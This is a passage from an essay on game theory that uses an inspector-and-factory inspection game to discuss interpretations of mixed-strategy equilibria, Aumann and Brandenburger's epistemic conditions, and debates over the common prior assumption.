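As the variation shrinks, the probabilities approach 0.2 and 0.1. Harsanyi proved that the same holds for nearly all games in which the players move at the same time. In games with several moves, some mixed equilibria have no purified version. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) extends his method to such games by adding a private shock to each player's payoff at every possible end of the game.

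Sugden objects in a footnote that purification avoids the problem only by refusing to accept that the stated payoffs could be the real ones. If a visit costs exactly 1 every day and everyone knows it, Harsanyi's argument gives the inspector no reason to follow a mixed strategy. The objection is logically correct, but it is less worrying in practice, because no agency's costs are exactly constant and purification needs only a little variation.

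Purification also needs the variation to stay private, which is a bigger problem for an agency. Visits cost less when the roads are clear, and the factory manager can see the road conditions too. A manager who could work out the inspector's exact cost would know which days had no inspection and would violate on all of them, about 79 per cent of days. An inspector who relies on daily convenience may therefore be much easier to predict than one who rolls a die.

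### Many players, none of whom randomises

The probabilities in a mixed strategy can also describe a population of players. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, imagines a large population for each role in the game, with one member of each drawn at random for every encounter. It makes no difference to the opponent whether every member mixes or a fixed share always takes one action and the rest always take the other. If 100 of 1,000 factories always violate and the other 900 never do, an inspector who visits one at random faces a 10 per cent chance of a violation.

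This interpretation describes offenders rather well. Munich's habitual fare dodgers did not decide at each tram stop whether to pay. A police force might also contain both zealous and lazy officers, so drivers face a random chance of a patrol even though no officer randomises. The interpretation is harder to apply to a single agency that draws up one schedule.

The frequencies stay hidden only while the players are anonymous. If the agency keeps records and learns which 100 factories always violate, it can visit those and ignore the rest. Its average loss then falls from 1 per occasion to 0.1, until the offenders notice and change their behavior.

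Something must also keep the share of offenders near 10 per cent, since a factory does equally well in either group. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, object that anyone using this interpretation must specify the evolutionary forces that rule out other steady states. Models of learning give it mixed support. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* combines the crowd interpretation with Harsanyi's small payoff differences and finds that learning can sometimes justify a mixed equilibrium, though its stability often depends on how the payoff differences are spread across the population. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011), which traces the crowd interpretation to John Nash, shows that some mixed equilibria have no counterpart in a finite population.

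None of this directly answers Sugden's objection, which concerns what a rational player should do in a game played only once. A stable pattern across a population of factories gives no single factory a reason to be among the 100 rather than the 900.

### The probabilities as beliefs

Aumann drops the assumption that players randomise. He finds it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin, and he points out that a player's randomising only keeps the other players from deviating. In his account, each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities express what the other players believe about it. The inspector's 0.2 is then the probability the factory assigns to a visit, and the factory's 0.1 is the probability the inspector assigns to a violation. In equilibrium, neither side assigns any probability to an action that would be a mistake for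 the other to take.

This removes the need to justify mixing, but Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the equilibrium then predicts very little about behaviour, only that each player chooses some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. When the chance of a violation is 10 per cent, every inspection rate from 0 to 1 is a best reply for the agency. An agency that never inspected would therefore be consistent with the theory, provided that the factories still believed the chance of an inspection was 20 per cent.

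Sugden's deeper complaint concerns the private information that, in Aumann's model, leads each player to a choice. In a mixed equilibrium the player is indifferent, so this information cannot be a reason to prefer one action. Sugden concludes that it must be a psychological impulse. In his coin game, both players must believe that A will feel the impulse to play heads with a probability of exactly 1/3. They would have deduced a fact about A's psychology from the payoffs and the assumption of rationality, without using any psychology. Sugden calls this result "astounding". He accepts that it follows from the assumptions, but criticizes one of them, the common prior.

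The inspector's behavior is even more puzzling, because the inspection probability of 0.2 depends only on the factory's payoffs. If a legislator raised the penalty from 8 to 18, the inspector's urge to visit factories would have to become half as common, although nothing about the inspector had changed. Osborne and Rubinstein make a related criticism of equilibria that rest on irrelevant signals. If a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium.

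Purification answers this puzzle well, and Sugden partly acknowledges this in a footnote suggesting that the mysterious information might be the player's private payoff. With costs between 0.9 and 1.1, the higher penalty lowers the inspector's cut-off from 0.941 to 0.921, and the chance of a visit falls from 0.206 to 0.104. The range of costs is unchanged, but the factory now violates very slightly less often, so a visit must cost less to be worth making. The exact probability comes from the inspector's decision, so nobody has to deduce how often an urge will strike. The footnote's objection still stands, since the payoffs are no longer the ones first stated.

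In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Ariel Rubinstein (1991) suggests that much of the confusion comes from the word "strategy". Theorists usually define a strategy as a plan of action, but he argues that they do not use the word consistently in that sense. On the view he endorses, an equilibrium strategy describes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. The inspector's 0.2 would then partly describe the factory's reasoning, as the estimated chance of inspection at which complying and violating both make sense. Rubinstein can accept this because he thinks game theory studies the concepts people use to reason about conflict rather than trying to predict what they do. His reading explains what the number means, but it gives an inspector little help in deciding when to inspect.

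### A small risk of discovery

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting mixed strategy equilibria*, try to combine the belief view with the older idea that players mix to conceal their intentions. In their model, each player thinks the opponent may learn their mixed strategy before acting, but not the action it will produce. Players differ in how likely they think this is, and each player's estimate is private.

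Even a slight suspicion that the factory has learned the inspection probability can end the inspector's indifference. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of this. If the factory has learned the probability, it will violate whenever that probability is below 0.2 and otherwise comply. If it has not, it violates with probability 0.1 as before.

| Inspection probability | Payoff if the factory does not know it | Payoff if the factory knows it | Expected payoff |
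| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −10 | −1.45 |
| 0.15 | −1 | −8.65 | −1.38 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.965 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A probability of 0.2 is now strictly the best choice. At exactly 0.2 the factory is indifferent, and the table shows the case where it complies. If it might not comply, the inspector can choose a slightly higher probability. Any suspicion, however small, produces this ranking, though the advantage shrinks as the suspicion does.

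Reny and Robson prove that suspicions of this kind can support nearly every mixed equilibrium of a two-player game, and that almost all players then strictly prefer what they do. A player's equilibrium mixture then combines deliberate randomising with the opponent's uncertainty about which mixture the player has chosen. They also show that some deliberate randomising remains whenever the best replies form a cycle, as in the inspection game.

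This reply seems the best one for an inspector. It leaves the payoffs as stated, so Sugden's answer to Harsanyi does not apply to it. The reply does relax his rule that the players learn about each other only through their moves. But schedules leak and staff talk, so an agency that puts the risk of a leak at zero is probably wrong.

The inspector may still not want to follow the die once it has landed. The factory complies if it has discovered the inspection probability, so the overall chance of a violation is 0.095, slightly below 0.1. An inspector whose die lands on "visit" therefore expects to lose 1 by going and only 0.95 by staying at home. Zollman finds this pattern in several theories that allow people to prefer a mixture: once they see the result, they wish they could toss again. An inspector working alone may well stay at home. An agency can separate the draw from the visit by having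 head office draw the visits and order inspectors to make them.

### Different answers for the two sides

Public agencies randomise on purpose. Osborne and Rubinstein note that tax authorities audit at random, want taxpayers to know their strategy, and are not indifferent between audit rates. They conclude that the equilibrium concept does not capture the usual motive for randomising, which is to influence what others do. An authority that publicly commits to an audit rate has that motive in full, while the inspector in the table has it only to the extent of a 5 per cent suspicion.

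Fairness is another reason for a public body to draw lots. Zollman considers a parent who can attend only one child's event and a shelter with too few beds, where only a lottery treats people equally. Similarly, an agency that can make 200 visits to 1,000 similar factories can inspect each with the same probability of 0.2. But a lottery would be just as fair if the agency could make only 50 visits, so fairness cannot explain why the probability should be 0.2.

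Neither reason applies well to the factories. A firm has no duty to spread its violations fairly, and it would hardly want to publish its chance of breaking the law. The suspicion argument does work in theory. If a factory believes there is a 5 per cent chance that the agency will learn its violation probability, and an indifferent inspector stays at home, the factory does best to violate with probability one in ten. But its expected gain is only 0.01, and the agency would have to learn this probability without learning whether the factory had decided to violate.

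For the inspected side, a combination of the crowd and purification interpretations is more believable. Factories differ in how much they gain from violating. If their gains are spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.1, the 9.4 per cent with the most to gain violate and the others comply, each for its own reasons. Unlike the idea that factories roll dice, this can be tested, because the violators should be the firms whose waste is most expensive to treat. Once the agency can recognise those firms, the 9.4 per cent average is no longer the right estimate for any particular factory, and giving them all an equal chance of a visit is no longer sensible.

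## What must the two sides know or believe for the equilibrium to hold?

The equilibrium needs the same two estimates whether a factory's violations come from a die, from small private gains or from its place in a crowd of firms. The factory must estimate the chance of a visit at 0.2, and the inspector must estimate the chance of a violation at 0.1. Game theorists call the probabilities that one player assigns to the other players' actions a conjecture. Both estimates must be exact, because a player whose estimate is even slightly off is no longer indifferent between its options. What could lead two organisations that never consult each other to exactly these figures?

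In 1987, Robert Aumann assumed a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. In 1995, he and Adam Brandenburger dropped both assumptions for two-player games, but assumed that each side knows the other's conjecture.

### States of the world and the common prior

Aumann begins with a set of states of the world. Each state specifies everything that any player might be unsure about, including what every player does. Each player has an information partition, which divides the states into groups. The player knows which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one.

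Suppose the factory violates when its waste tank is full and complies otherwise. The inspector visits after hearing a rumour that the tank is full, and also on some days without a rumour, when a van is free. That makes six states, with these probabilities:

| | Tank has room: factory complies | Tank full: factory violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rumour: inspector visits** | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **No rumour, van free: inspector visits** | 0.09 | 0.01 |
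| **No rumour, no van: inspector stays at home** | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The inspector knows the row and the factory knows the column. After a rumour, the inspector puts the probability of a violation at 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The other two rows give the same probability, so the rumour doesn't help the inspector predict a violation. A manager with a full tank puts the probability of a visit at 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.

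The six probabilities are a common prior. A distribution *p* over the states is a common prior if every player's beliefs come from conditioning *p* on what that player knows. A player who knows only that the true state is in a group *G* must therefore give each state *s* in *G* the probability *p*(*s*)/*p*(*G*). Players with a common prior can disagree only if they have different information.

A state includes even the inspector's own decision. Aumann justifies this by taking the view of an outside observer who, like the factory, does not know what the inspector will choose. He also argues that the players cannot be unsure about the partitions themselves. If the factory did not know whether the inspector hears rumours, the states would be incomplete, and the analyst would have to split each one in two, according to whether the inspector hears them.

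### From a common prior to the Nash mixture

A player is rational at a state if their action there maximises their expected payoff, given what they know. Anything true at every state is common knowledge, so if every player is rational at every state, their rationality is common knowledge. Aumann proved in 1987 that if the players also have a common prior, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

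The proof uses the rows in which the inspector visits. Let *r* be the prior probability of such a row and *v* the probability the inspector assigns to a violation there. A visit costs *c* and a missed violation costs *d*, so visiting is rational only if *dv* ≥ *c*. We multiply each row's inequality by its *r* and add the results. The *rv* terms add up to the prior probability that a visit coincides with a violation, and the *r* terms to the prior probability of a visit. The sum is therefore exactly the condition for obeying the recommendation "inspect" in a correlated equilibrium. The same steps work for every action of every player in any finite game. They need a common prior because all the obedience conditions must hold for the same distribution, whereas with different priors each player's conditions would hold for that player's own prior.

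Most games have many correlated equilibria, but the basic inspection game has only one, in which the inspector visits with probability 0.2 and the factory independently violates with probability 0.1. Under Aumann's two assumptions, these are therefore the prior probabilities of a visit and a violation.

That result concerns averages, and the inspector's conjecture might still vary from one row to another. It turns out that it can't. Whenever the inspector visits, the conjecture must be at least 0.1, or the visit would be a mistake. Its average over all visits is the chance that a visit finds a violation, which is 0.02 out of 0.20, or 0.1. Numbers that are never below 0.1 and average 0.1 must all equal 0.1. The other three actions work in the same way:

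| Action | Rational only if the conjecture is | Average conjecture when the player takes this action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector visits | at least 0.1 | 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 |
| Inspector stays at home | at most 0.1 | 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1 |
| Factory complies | at least 0.2 | 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2 |
| Factory violates | at most 0.2 | 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2 |

Every conjecture therefore equals the Nash probability at every state with positive prior probability, so the conjectures are also common knowledge.

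Suppose the rumour were reliable, so that the first row of the earlier table read 0.08 and 0.02 and the second read 0.10 and 0. The overall rates of visits and violations would not change, and inspectors would still find a violation on one visit in ten. But on a day without a rumour, an inspector with a free van would be sure that the factory was complying and would stay at home, so the table would no longer describe rational players. In chicken, by contrast, a driver's beliefs can vary with the device's instruction.

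The manager who watched for a car outside the local hotel had a conjecture that changed from day to day, so one of Aumann's assumptions must have failed in this case. The factory violated whenever the car was away. Under a common prior, an inspector who stayed at home would therefore have put the chance of a violation at 0.53, which would have made staying at home irrational. The inspector had not noticed that the car revealed anything, and so held a belief that no common prior could support.

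Common knowledge of rationality alone gives much less. Consider these beliefs:

| Action | Conjecture | Expected payoff | Expected payoff from the other action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector visits | 0.30 chance of a violation | −1 | −3 |
| Inspector stays at home | 0.05 chance of a violation | −0.5 | −1 |
| Factory complies | 0.40 chance of a visit | 0 | −2 |
| Factory violates | 0.10 chance of a visit | 1 | 0 |

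Both players are rational at every state, and neither is ever indifferent, yet no conjecture equals the Nash probability. These beliefs cannot come from a common prior, because the inspector thinks that visits tend to coincide with violations, the factory thinks that visits tend to miss them, and no single distribution can make both true.

Aumann calls the result of such beliefs a subjective correlated equilibrium. He shows that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (an action is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better), each player can expect almost their own highest payoff in the table. In the inspection game, the inspector could expect nearly 0, which requires compliance, while the factory expected nearly 2, which requires undetected violations.

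The theorem is more robust to small doubts about rationality than to separate priors. *Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* replaces common knowledge of rationality with a high degree of belief in it, and finds that behaviour follows the paper's modified form of correlated equilibrium, which changes continuously with that degree of belief.

The prior also has to cover each player's own behaviour. In the example, the prior gives the inspector a 20 per cent chance of visiting, as if the inspector had held a view on this before learning about rumours and vans. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, leave players' beliefs about their own behaviour out of their models, because they want an observer to be able, in principle, to elicit every belief through bets. An inspector with a bet on "I will visit" could visit just to collect, so the bet would not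 reliably reveal the inspector's belief. They add that this choice affects precisely the results that rely on a common prior.

### When each side knows the other's conjecture

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) observe in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that if every player is rational and knows which actions the others will take, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best reply to the rest. The inspection game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so a rational inspector and a rational factory can never both know what the other will do.

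The two-player theorem assumes that the players know each other's conjectures, meaning their beliefs about what the other will do, rather than each other's actions. If both players also know the game's payoffs and know that both of them are rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires neither a common prior nor common knowledge, and to "know" something here means only to assign it probability 1.

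The proof starts with any action that the inspector thinks the factory might choose. The inspector is certain of the factory's payoffs, conjecture and rationality, so there must be a state in which the inspector is right about all three and the factory takes this action. The action is therefore a best reply to the factory's conjecture. By the same argument, every action that the factory thinks the inspector might choose is a best reply to the inspector's conjecture. Two conjectures with this property form a Nash equilibrium.

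Suppose the factory puts the chance of a visit at 0.3 and the inspector knows this. A rational factory would comply, so the inspector must put the chance of a violation at zero. If the factory knows that, it must expect no visit, which contradicts the 0.3. Putting the chance of a visit at 0.1 also leads to a contradiction, because the inspector would be sure of a violation and the factory would then be sure of a visit. Only 0.2 avoids a contradiction, because the inspector can then think that the factory might comply or violate. The inspector must put the chance of a violation at 0.1, because otherwise the factory would be sure of a visit or sure of none.

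Each player must know that the other is rational; it is not enough that both are. Suppose again that the factory's conjecture is that a visit has probability 0.3, but the inspector thinks that one manager in ten breaks the rule even when it does not pay. The inspector's conjecture is then that a violation has probability 0.1, which makes visiting and staying home equally good, so the factory can consistently expect a visit with probability 0.3. Each side knows the other's conjecture and the payoffs, and both are in fact rational. Yet these conjectures are not an equilibrium, because violating does not pay when a visit has probability 0.3, so a rational factory would never violate.

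Each side must also know the other's conjecture exactly. An inspector who thought the factory's conjecture was equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.21 would put the chance of a violation at 0.5 and visit at once. Aumann and Brandenburger defend the assumption with the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers, and so knows what he expects of her. A factory that reads the agency's compliance figures is in a similar position. It is less clear how the agency would learn the factory's conjecture to two decimal places.

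The theorem also does not predict how often inspections or violations will occur. Osborne and Rubinstein made this criticism of treating the probabilities as beliefs. The common-prior theorem is stronger here because its prior gives the probabilities of the actions as well as the conjectures.

In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) show how much of the equilibrium remains when a side does not know that the other is rational. They consider which actions are plausible in a game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. They require that all of a player's plausible actions be best replies to a single belief, and that plausible actions stay plausible when implausible ones are removed.

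If visiting and complying were the only plausible actions in the inspection game, the analyst could remove "violate". The inspector would then be certain of compliance, so visiting would no longer be a best reply. Every other way of leaving out an action fails similarly, so all four actions are plausible. This matches the equilibrium, in which both sides use both of their actions. But the conditions do not determine the probabilities, so they cannot be used to distinguish an inspection rate of 0.2 from one of 0.9.

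### One regulator and two firms

With three or more players, a player's conjecture covers combinations of the others' actions. A regulator may think that two firms tend to act alike, and the firms may disagree about what the regulator will do. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case still assumes mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality, but it also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. Under these conditions, all the other players hold the same conjecture about what any given player will do, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

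Common knowledge of the players' conjectures and a common prior together make the players' actions independent. If the regulator's conjecture about the firms is common knowledge, it is the same whatever the regulator has privately learned or decided to do. Under a common prior, the firms' actions are then independent of the regulator's. The same argument applies to each firm, so no player can consistently believe that the other two players' actions are correlated.

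In their counterexample, Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while Matt chooses between a certain payoff of 2 and a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. The same payoffs can describe a regulator and two polluters, a tannery and a brewery, that each discharge waste into either the north or the south stream. The tannery gains 1 if both use the same stream, because nobody can then tell whose waste it is, and the brewery gains 1 if they use different streams. The regulator can do office work worth 2 or send a sampling boat, which detects waste only where both firms discharge it. Sending the boat is worth 3 if it detects waste and 0 if it doesn't. The boat does not affect the firms' payoffs.

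In equilibrium each firm uses each stream with probability 1/2. They use the same stream half of the time, so the boat is worth 1.5 and the regulator stays in the office. But suppose the regulator holds this conjecture:

| | Brewery north | Brewery south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tannery north** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Tannery south** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The regulator now believes there is a 3/4 chance that the firms use the same stream, so sending the boat is worth 2.25 and the regulator sends it. Each firm is sure that the boat will come and thinks the other firm is equally likely to use either stream, regardless of which stream it uses itself. All of this can be common knowledge, along with everyone's rationality. The three players also agree on how each individual player will act, since the regulator too gives each firm a 1/2 chance of using each stream. Yet these shared conjectures are not a Nash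 equilibrium, because sending the boat would be a mistake if the firms chose their streams independently.

The firms and the regulator have no common prior, because any prior that fits the firms' beliefs gives a shared stream a probability of 1/2, and any prior that fits the regulator's gives it 3/4.

A common prior is not enough either if the conjectures are only mutual knowledge. In another of their examples, retold here with the same firms, both firms know the season and their own stream. The regulator knows neither, but receives one of four reports:

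| Season | Both firms use the same stream | The firms use different streams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dry** | 18/52, report B | 18/52, report A |
| **Normal** | 6/52, report C | 6/52, report B |
| **Wet** | 2/52, report D | 2/52, report C |

The probability of a shared stream is 18 out of 24 after report B and 6 out of 8 after report C, so in both cases the regulator's estimate is 3/4 and the boat goes out. The boat also goes out after report D, which makes a shared stream certain, but not after report A, which rules one out.

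Now suppose the season is normal and the firms use the same stream. The firms know that the regulator has report B or C, so they know its conjecture. If the regulator has report C, it knows that the season is normal or wet, and in both cases the firms are certain that the boat will come. Everyone then knows everyone's conjectures, yet the regulator sends the boat when doing so would not be justified if the firms acted independently. But the firms cannot rule out report B, which would make the regulator think the season was probably dry, and in a dry season the firms expect the boat only half of the time. So the firms do not know that the regulator knows their conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger note that adding more such layers produces counterexamples for any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows".

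Beliefs about the correlation between violations at two factories matter to an agency when two violations together do more harm, or are easier to detect, than the same two apart. If the agency instead loses 10 for each missed violation, its expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each factory, whether or not the violations tend to coincide. If it can also decide on each visit separately, it is playing two separate inspection games, and the two-player theorem applies to each.

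### What later work weakened

Aumann and Brandenburger wrote that common knowledge plays a smaller role in Nash equilibrium than theorists had thought. Polak's working paper *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (1997), which preceded his published note of 1999, qualified this claim by showing that their conditions also imply common knowledge of rationality in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge. The reason is easiest to see when the conjectures are also common knowledge, because everyone can then check that each action anyone expects is a best reply, and everyone knows that the others can check it. The theorem for three or more players therefore assumes more about rationality than it appears to.

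*Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria* (Barelli, 2009) replaces the common prior with a weaker condition called action-consistency. A common prior implies that the players would never all accept a bet against each other, even one about their private beliefs. Action-consistency rules out only bets that an observer could settle by seeing what everyone did. An agency and a factory may therefore disagree about what the manager privately expected, as long as they would not bet against each other on visits and violations.

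The regulator and the tannery fail even this weaker test. The regulator would accept a bet that wins 1 if the firms use the same stream and pays out 2 if they do not, for an expected gain of 0.25. The tannery would take the other side, for an expected gain of 0.5. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* (Tsakas 2016) weakens the test further by ruling out only bets on a single player's action. Players who pass it are right about each opponent separately but may wrongly think that their opponents' actions are correlated. The regulator with the boat makes this mistake, so Tsakas's conditions do not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

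Hellman (2013), in *Weakly rational expectations*, also uses Barelli's condition to weaken the assumptions of Aumann's 1987 theorem. Players need not know that the others are rational, as long as all of them are rational at the states to which an action-consistent distribution gives positive probability. The argument that fixed every conjecture at 0.2 or 0.1 still works, because it used only the average conjecture for each action, and action-consistency constrains those averages.

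*Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Bach and Tsakas, 2014) proves that, in larger groups, conditions on only some pairs of players can be sufficient for Nash equilibrium, and that these conditions neither require nor imply mutual belief in rationality. *Generalized Nash equilibrium without common belief in rationality* (Bach and Perea, 2020) extends this work to players who are unsure of each other's payoffs.

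Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asked whether players could arrive at a common prior by themselves if they knew that everyone was rational and that everyone's beliefs would prove correct. He found that these two assumptions can contradict each other in games with several players, although they are consistent in two-player zero-sum games.

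### Sufficient but not necessary

These theorems give sufficient conditions for equilibrium, but none shows that the conditions are necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can reach a Nash equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. An agency that follows an old manual and a factory that follows its previous manager's habits could arrive at the equilibrium probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 by luck. So evidence that real inspectors lack a common prior would not prove that they are out of equilibrium.

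Dekel and Siniscalchi go further and conclude that equilibrium behaviour cannot arise from strategic reasoning alone. They think that learning may justify Nash equilibrium better. The inspection game supports their view. The 1995 theorem confirms that 0.2 and 0.1 form an equilibrium, but it assumes that each side already knows the other's figure. The 1987 theorem is a better explanation because it derives the figures from assumptions that do not mention them. But it relies on a common prior, which neither side can deduce from the payoffs.

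| Players | Assumptions | What follows | In the examples | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any number | Rationality; each player knows the others' actual actions | The actions form a Nash equilibrium | Impossible in the inspection game | Aumann and Brandenburger |
| Any number | Common knowledge of rationality; a common prior | The actions follow a correlated equilibrium | Conjectures of exactly 0.2 and 0.1, and matching probabilities of action | Aumann |
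| Any number | Common knowledge of rationality; separate priors | Subjective correlated equilibrium | Almost any outcome | Aumann |
| Two | Mutual knowledge of payoffs, rationality and conjectures | The conjectures form a Nash equilibrium | Conjectures of 0.2 and 0.1, but no prediction of how often anyone acts | Aumann and Brandenburger |
| Two | One belief justifies all of a player's plausible actions, which stay plausible when others are removed | In most games, the actions used in some Nash equilibrium | All four actions, without probabilities | Brandl and Brandt |
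| Three or more | Mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality; common knowledge of conjectures; a common prior | The conjectures agree and form a Nash equilibrium | The regulator stays in the office | Aumann and Brandenburger |
| Three or more | Mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality; action-consistency, with the same conjectures at every state it allows | The conjectures agree and form a Nash equilibrium | The regulator stays in the office | Barelli |
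| Three or more | As in Barelli's result, but excluding only bets on a single player's action | Correlated-belief equilibrium | The regulator may send the boat | Tsakas |

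## Is the common prior assumption justified?

Aumann's 1987 theorem predicts how often inspections and violations occur, but only if the inspector and the factory start from the same probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists have long let each person have their own utility function but have been so unwilling to let each person have their own probabilities. Aumann's answer is that tastes are personal by nature, whereas an estimate can be biased, which is why people ask experts how likely rain is but not whether to enjoy it. He accepts that two people with different information may hold different probabilities, but sees no rational basis for a difference if they have always had the same information.

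Suppose the agency's head office puts the chance of a visit at 0.2 and the factory puts it at 0.1. On Aumann's view, one of them must know something the other does not, perhaps that the agency has just hired more inspectors.

### The same evidence, two answers

Sugden agrees that reason cannot require two people with the same information to disagree, but argues that it may permit them to, because the evidence may leave more than one belief open. Aumann's defence works only if valid reasoning leads from any body of information to a single set of beliefs. Sugden calls that premise "just as much an act of faith" as the assumption that every game has a uniquely rational solution.

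Suppose two managers know that inspectors came on 2 of the last 10 occasions. The first uses the observed frequency and expects a visit with probability 0.2. The second started by treating every visit rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to get 3/12, or 0.25. Neither has made a mistake, but the first is indifferent between complying and violating, while the second strictly prefers to comply. More data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. After 200 visits in 1,000 occasions, the second manager's estimate is 201/1,002, or about 0.2006, so the second manager still strictly prefers to comply.

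John Harsanyi thought that rational people could identify the right prior using criteria such as simplicity, or treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. Hédoin accepts that two people may agree on the odds of a lottery if both believe it is fair. He argues that social events are different, because the correct estimate depends on what other people believe. A manager has reason to use Harsanyi's criteria only if the inspector uses them too, and the manager must also form a belief about whether the inspector does.

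The indifference criterion is self-defeating in the inspection game. If each side treats the other's two actions as equally likely, the inspector visits for certain and the factory complies for certain, so both estimates of 0.5 are wrong. Harsanyi's "tracing procedure" starts from such probabilities and revises them step by step towards an equilibrium. Sugden objects that nobody has shown that a rational player must follow those steps, or explained why the players should start from the same probabilities.

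He also reverses the deduction about impulses. If rationality is common knowledge and the players share a prior, the factory must give probability 0.2 to whatever impulse moves the inspector to visit. If a rational manager could give that impulse probability 0.3 instead, the two assumptions cannot both be true. Nothing in the definition of rationality rules out such a manager, so the common prior assumption includes a factual claim about what people believe about each other's minds.

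### Prior to what?

A new inspector and a manager with thirty years at the factory have never had the same information. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that this matters on either reading of the model. If the prior describes beliefs the players really held at some earlier time, nothing ensures that those beliefs were identical, and the inspector must also have assigned a probability to his own later visit. If there was no earlier time, the model describes only present beliefs: what the factory expects, what it thinks the inspector expects, and so on. The prior is then only notation, and Gul thinks an assumption about it is impossible to interpret.

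Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. According to Hédoin, Aumann derived a common prior by assuming that players with the same information have the same probabilities and that players update by Bayes' rule. Hédoin calls this defence tautological, and he is right, since the first assumption is the claim that Gul and Sugden dispute. More charitably, Hédoin reads Aumann as describing a method in which economists choose to explain differences in behaviour by differences in information.

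One practical argument for assuming a common prior is that an economist who may pick different priors for different people can explain anything. Hédoin, drawing on Morris, replies that economists already vary preferences freely, which is no less arbitrary. The inspection game supports his reply, because an analyst who sees violations on 30 per cent of occasions can explain the figure either with odd beliefs or by keeping the common prior and assuming that a visit costs the inspector 3 instead of 1.

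Lecouteux (2018), in *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, takes Gul's criticism further by describing the priors as a mathematical artefact rather than beliefs that any player holds. On his account, these models represent players who are simply committed to equilibrium play. *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) explains that the analyst first finds an equilibrium and then constructs a prior that makes it rational. A prior constructed this way cannot explain why the players chose as they did or help an inspector decide what to do.

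Larrouy and Lecouteux want to replace the common prior assumption with a psychological theory in which players predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. An inspector who imagines being a nervous manager concludes that the factory will comply and doesn't visit, while one who imagines being a relaxed manager expects a violation and visits. This is a believable account of where conjectures come from, but the inspector's prediction depends on which manager the inspector imagines, so the theory gives no reason to expect 0.1. Larrouy and Lecouteux accept that the resulting choices need not form a correlated equilibrium.

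### The betting test

A common prior can be defined without an earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) took up this problem in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, and Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg, among others, developed a test based on betting. In a model with finitely many states, the players have a common prior if and only if there is no bet that all of them expect to win at every state.

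It is easy to prove that two sides with a common prior cannot both expect to gain from a bet. The payments in a bet add up to zero, so if both sides calculate their average gains from the same distribution, those gains also add up to zero and cannot both be positive. It is harder to prove the converse, that whenever there is no common prior, there is a bet from which both expect to gain.

Suppose the agency's head office draws its visits by lot and expects a visit on 20 per cent of occasions. The factory's manager has read the same plan but thinks that inspectors will call off half of their visits, and so expects 10 per cent. If the factory sells the agency a ticket for 0.15 that pays 1 if a visit takes place, the agency expects to gain 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, and the factory expects to gain 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

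Each side must still want the bet after learning that the other wants it. A manager who took the agency's offer as a sign of private information would raise their own estimate and might withdraw. With a common prior, this would always happen eventually. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior and their estimates for an event are common knowledge, the estimates are equal. Here the manager knows the agency's estimate and simply thinks it is too optimistic.

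Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, measures how far a set of beliefs is from having a common prior, and shows that this distance limits how much all the players can expect to gain from a bet, as a share of its largest payment. The factory risks a net loss of 0.85 on the ticket, so each side expects to gain about 6 per cent of the largest payment. No other bet on the visit would give both sides a higher share.

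The agency could make a visit just to collect on the ticket, which is the flaw Dekel and Siniscalchi saw in an inspector's bet on "I will visit". Guarino and Tsakas (2021), in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, avoid this problem by allowing only bets whose expected payoff to each player is the same whatever that player does. This rules out the ticket and any other simple bet on the visit rate. If the factory always expects a visit with probability 0.1 and the inspector always expects a violation with probability 0.3, these probabilities cannot conflict, because multiplying them gives a joint distribution that fits both.

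A conflict appears when beliefs vary with the action taken. The earlier example of rational players without a common prior is such a case, with an inspector who expects a violation with probability 0.30 when visiting and 0.05 when staying at home, and a factory that expects a visit with probability 0.40 when complying and 0.10 when violating. Both sides would accept this bet:

| | Factory complies | Factory violates |
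| --- | --- | --- |
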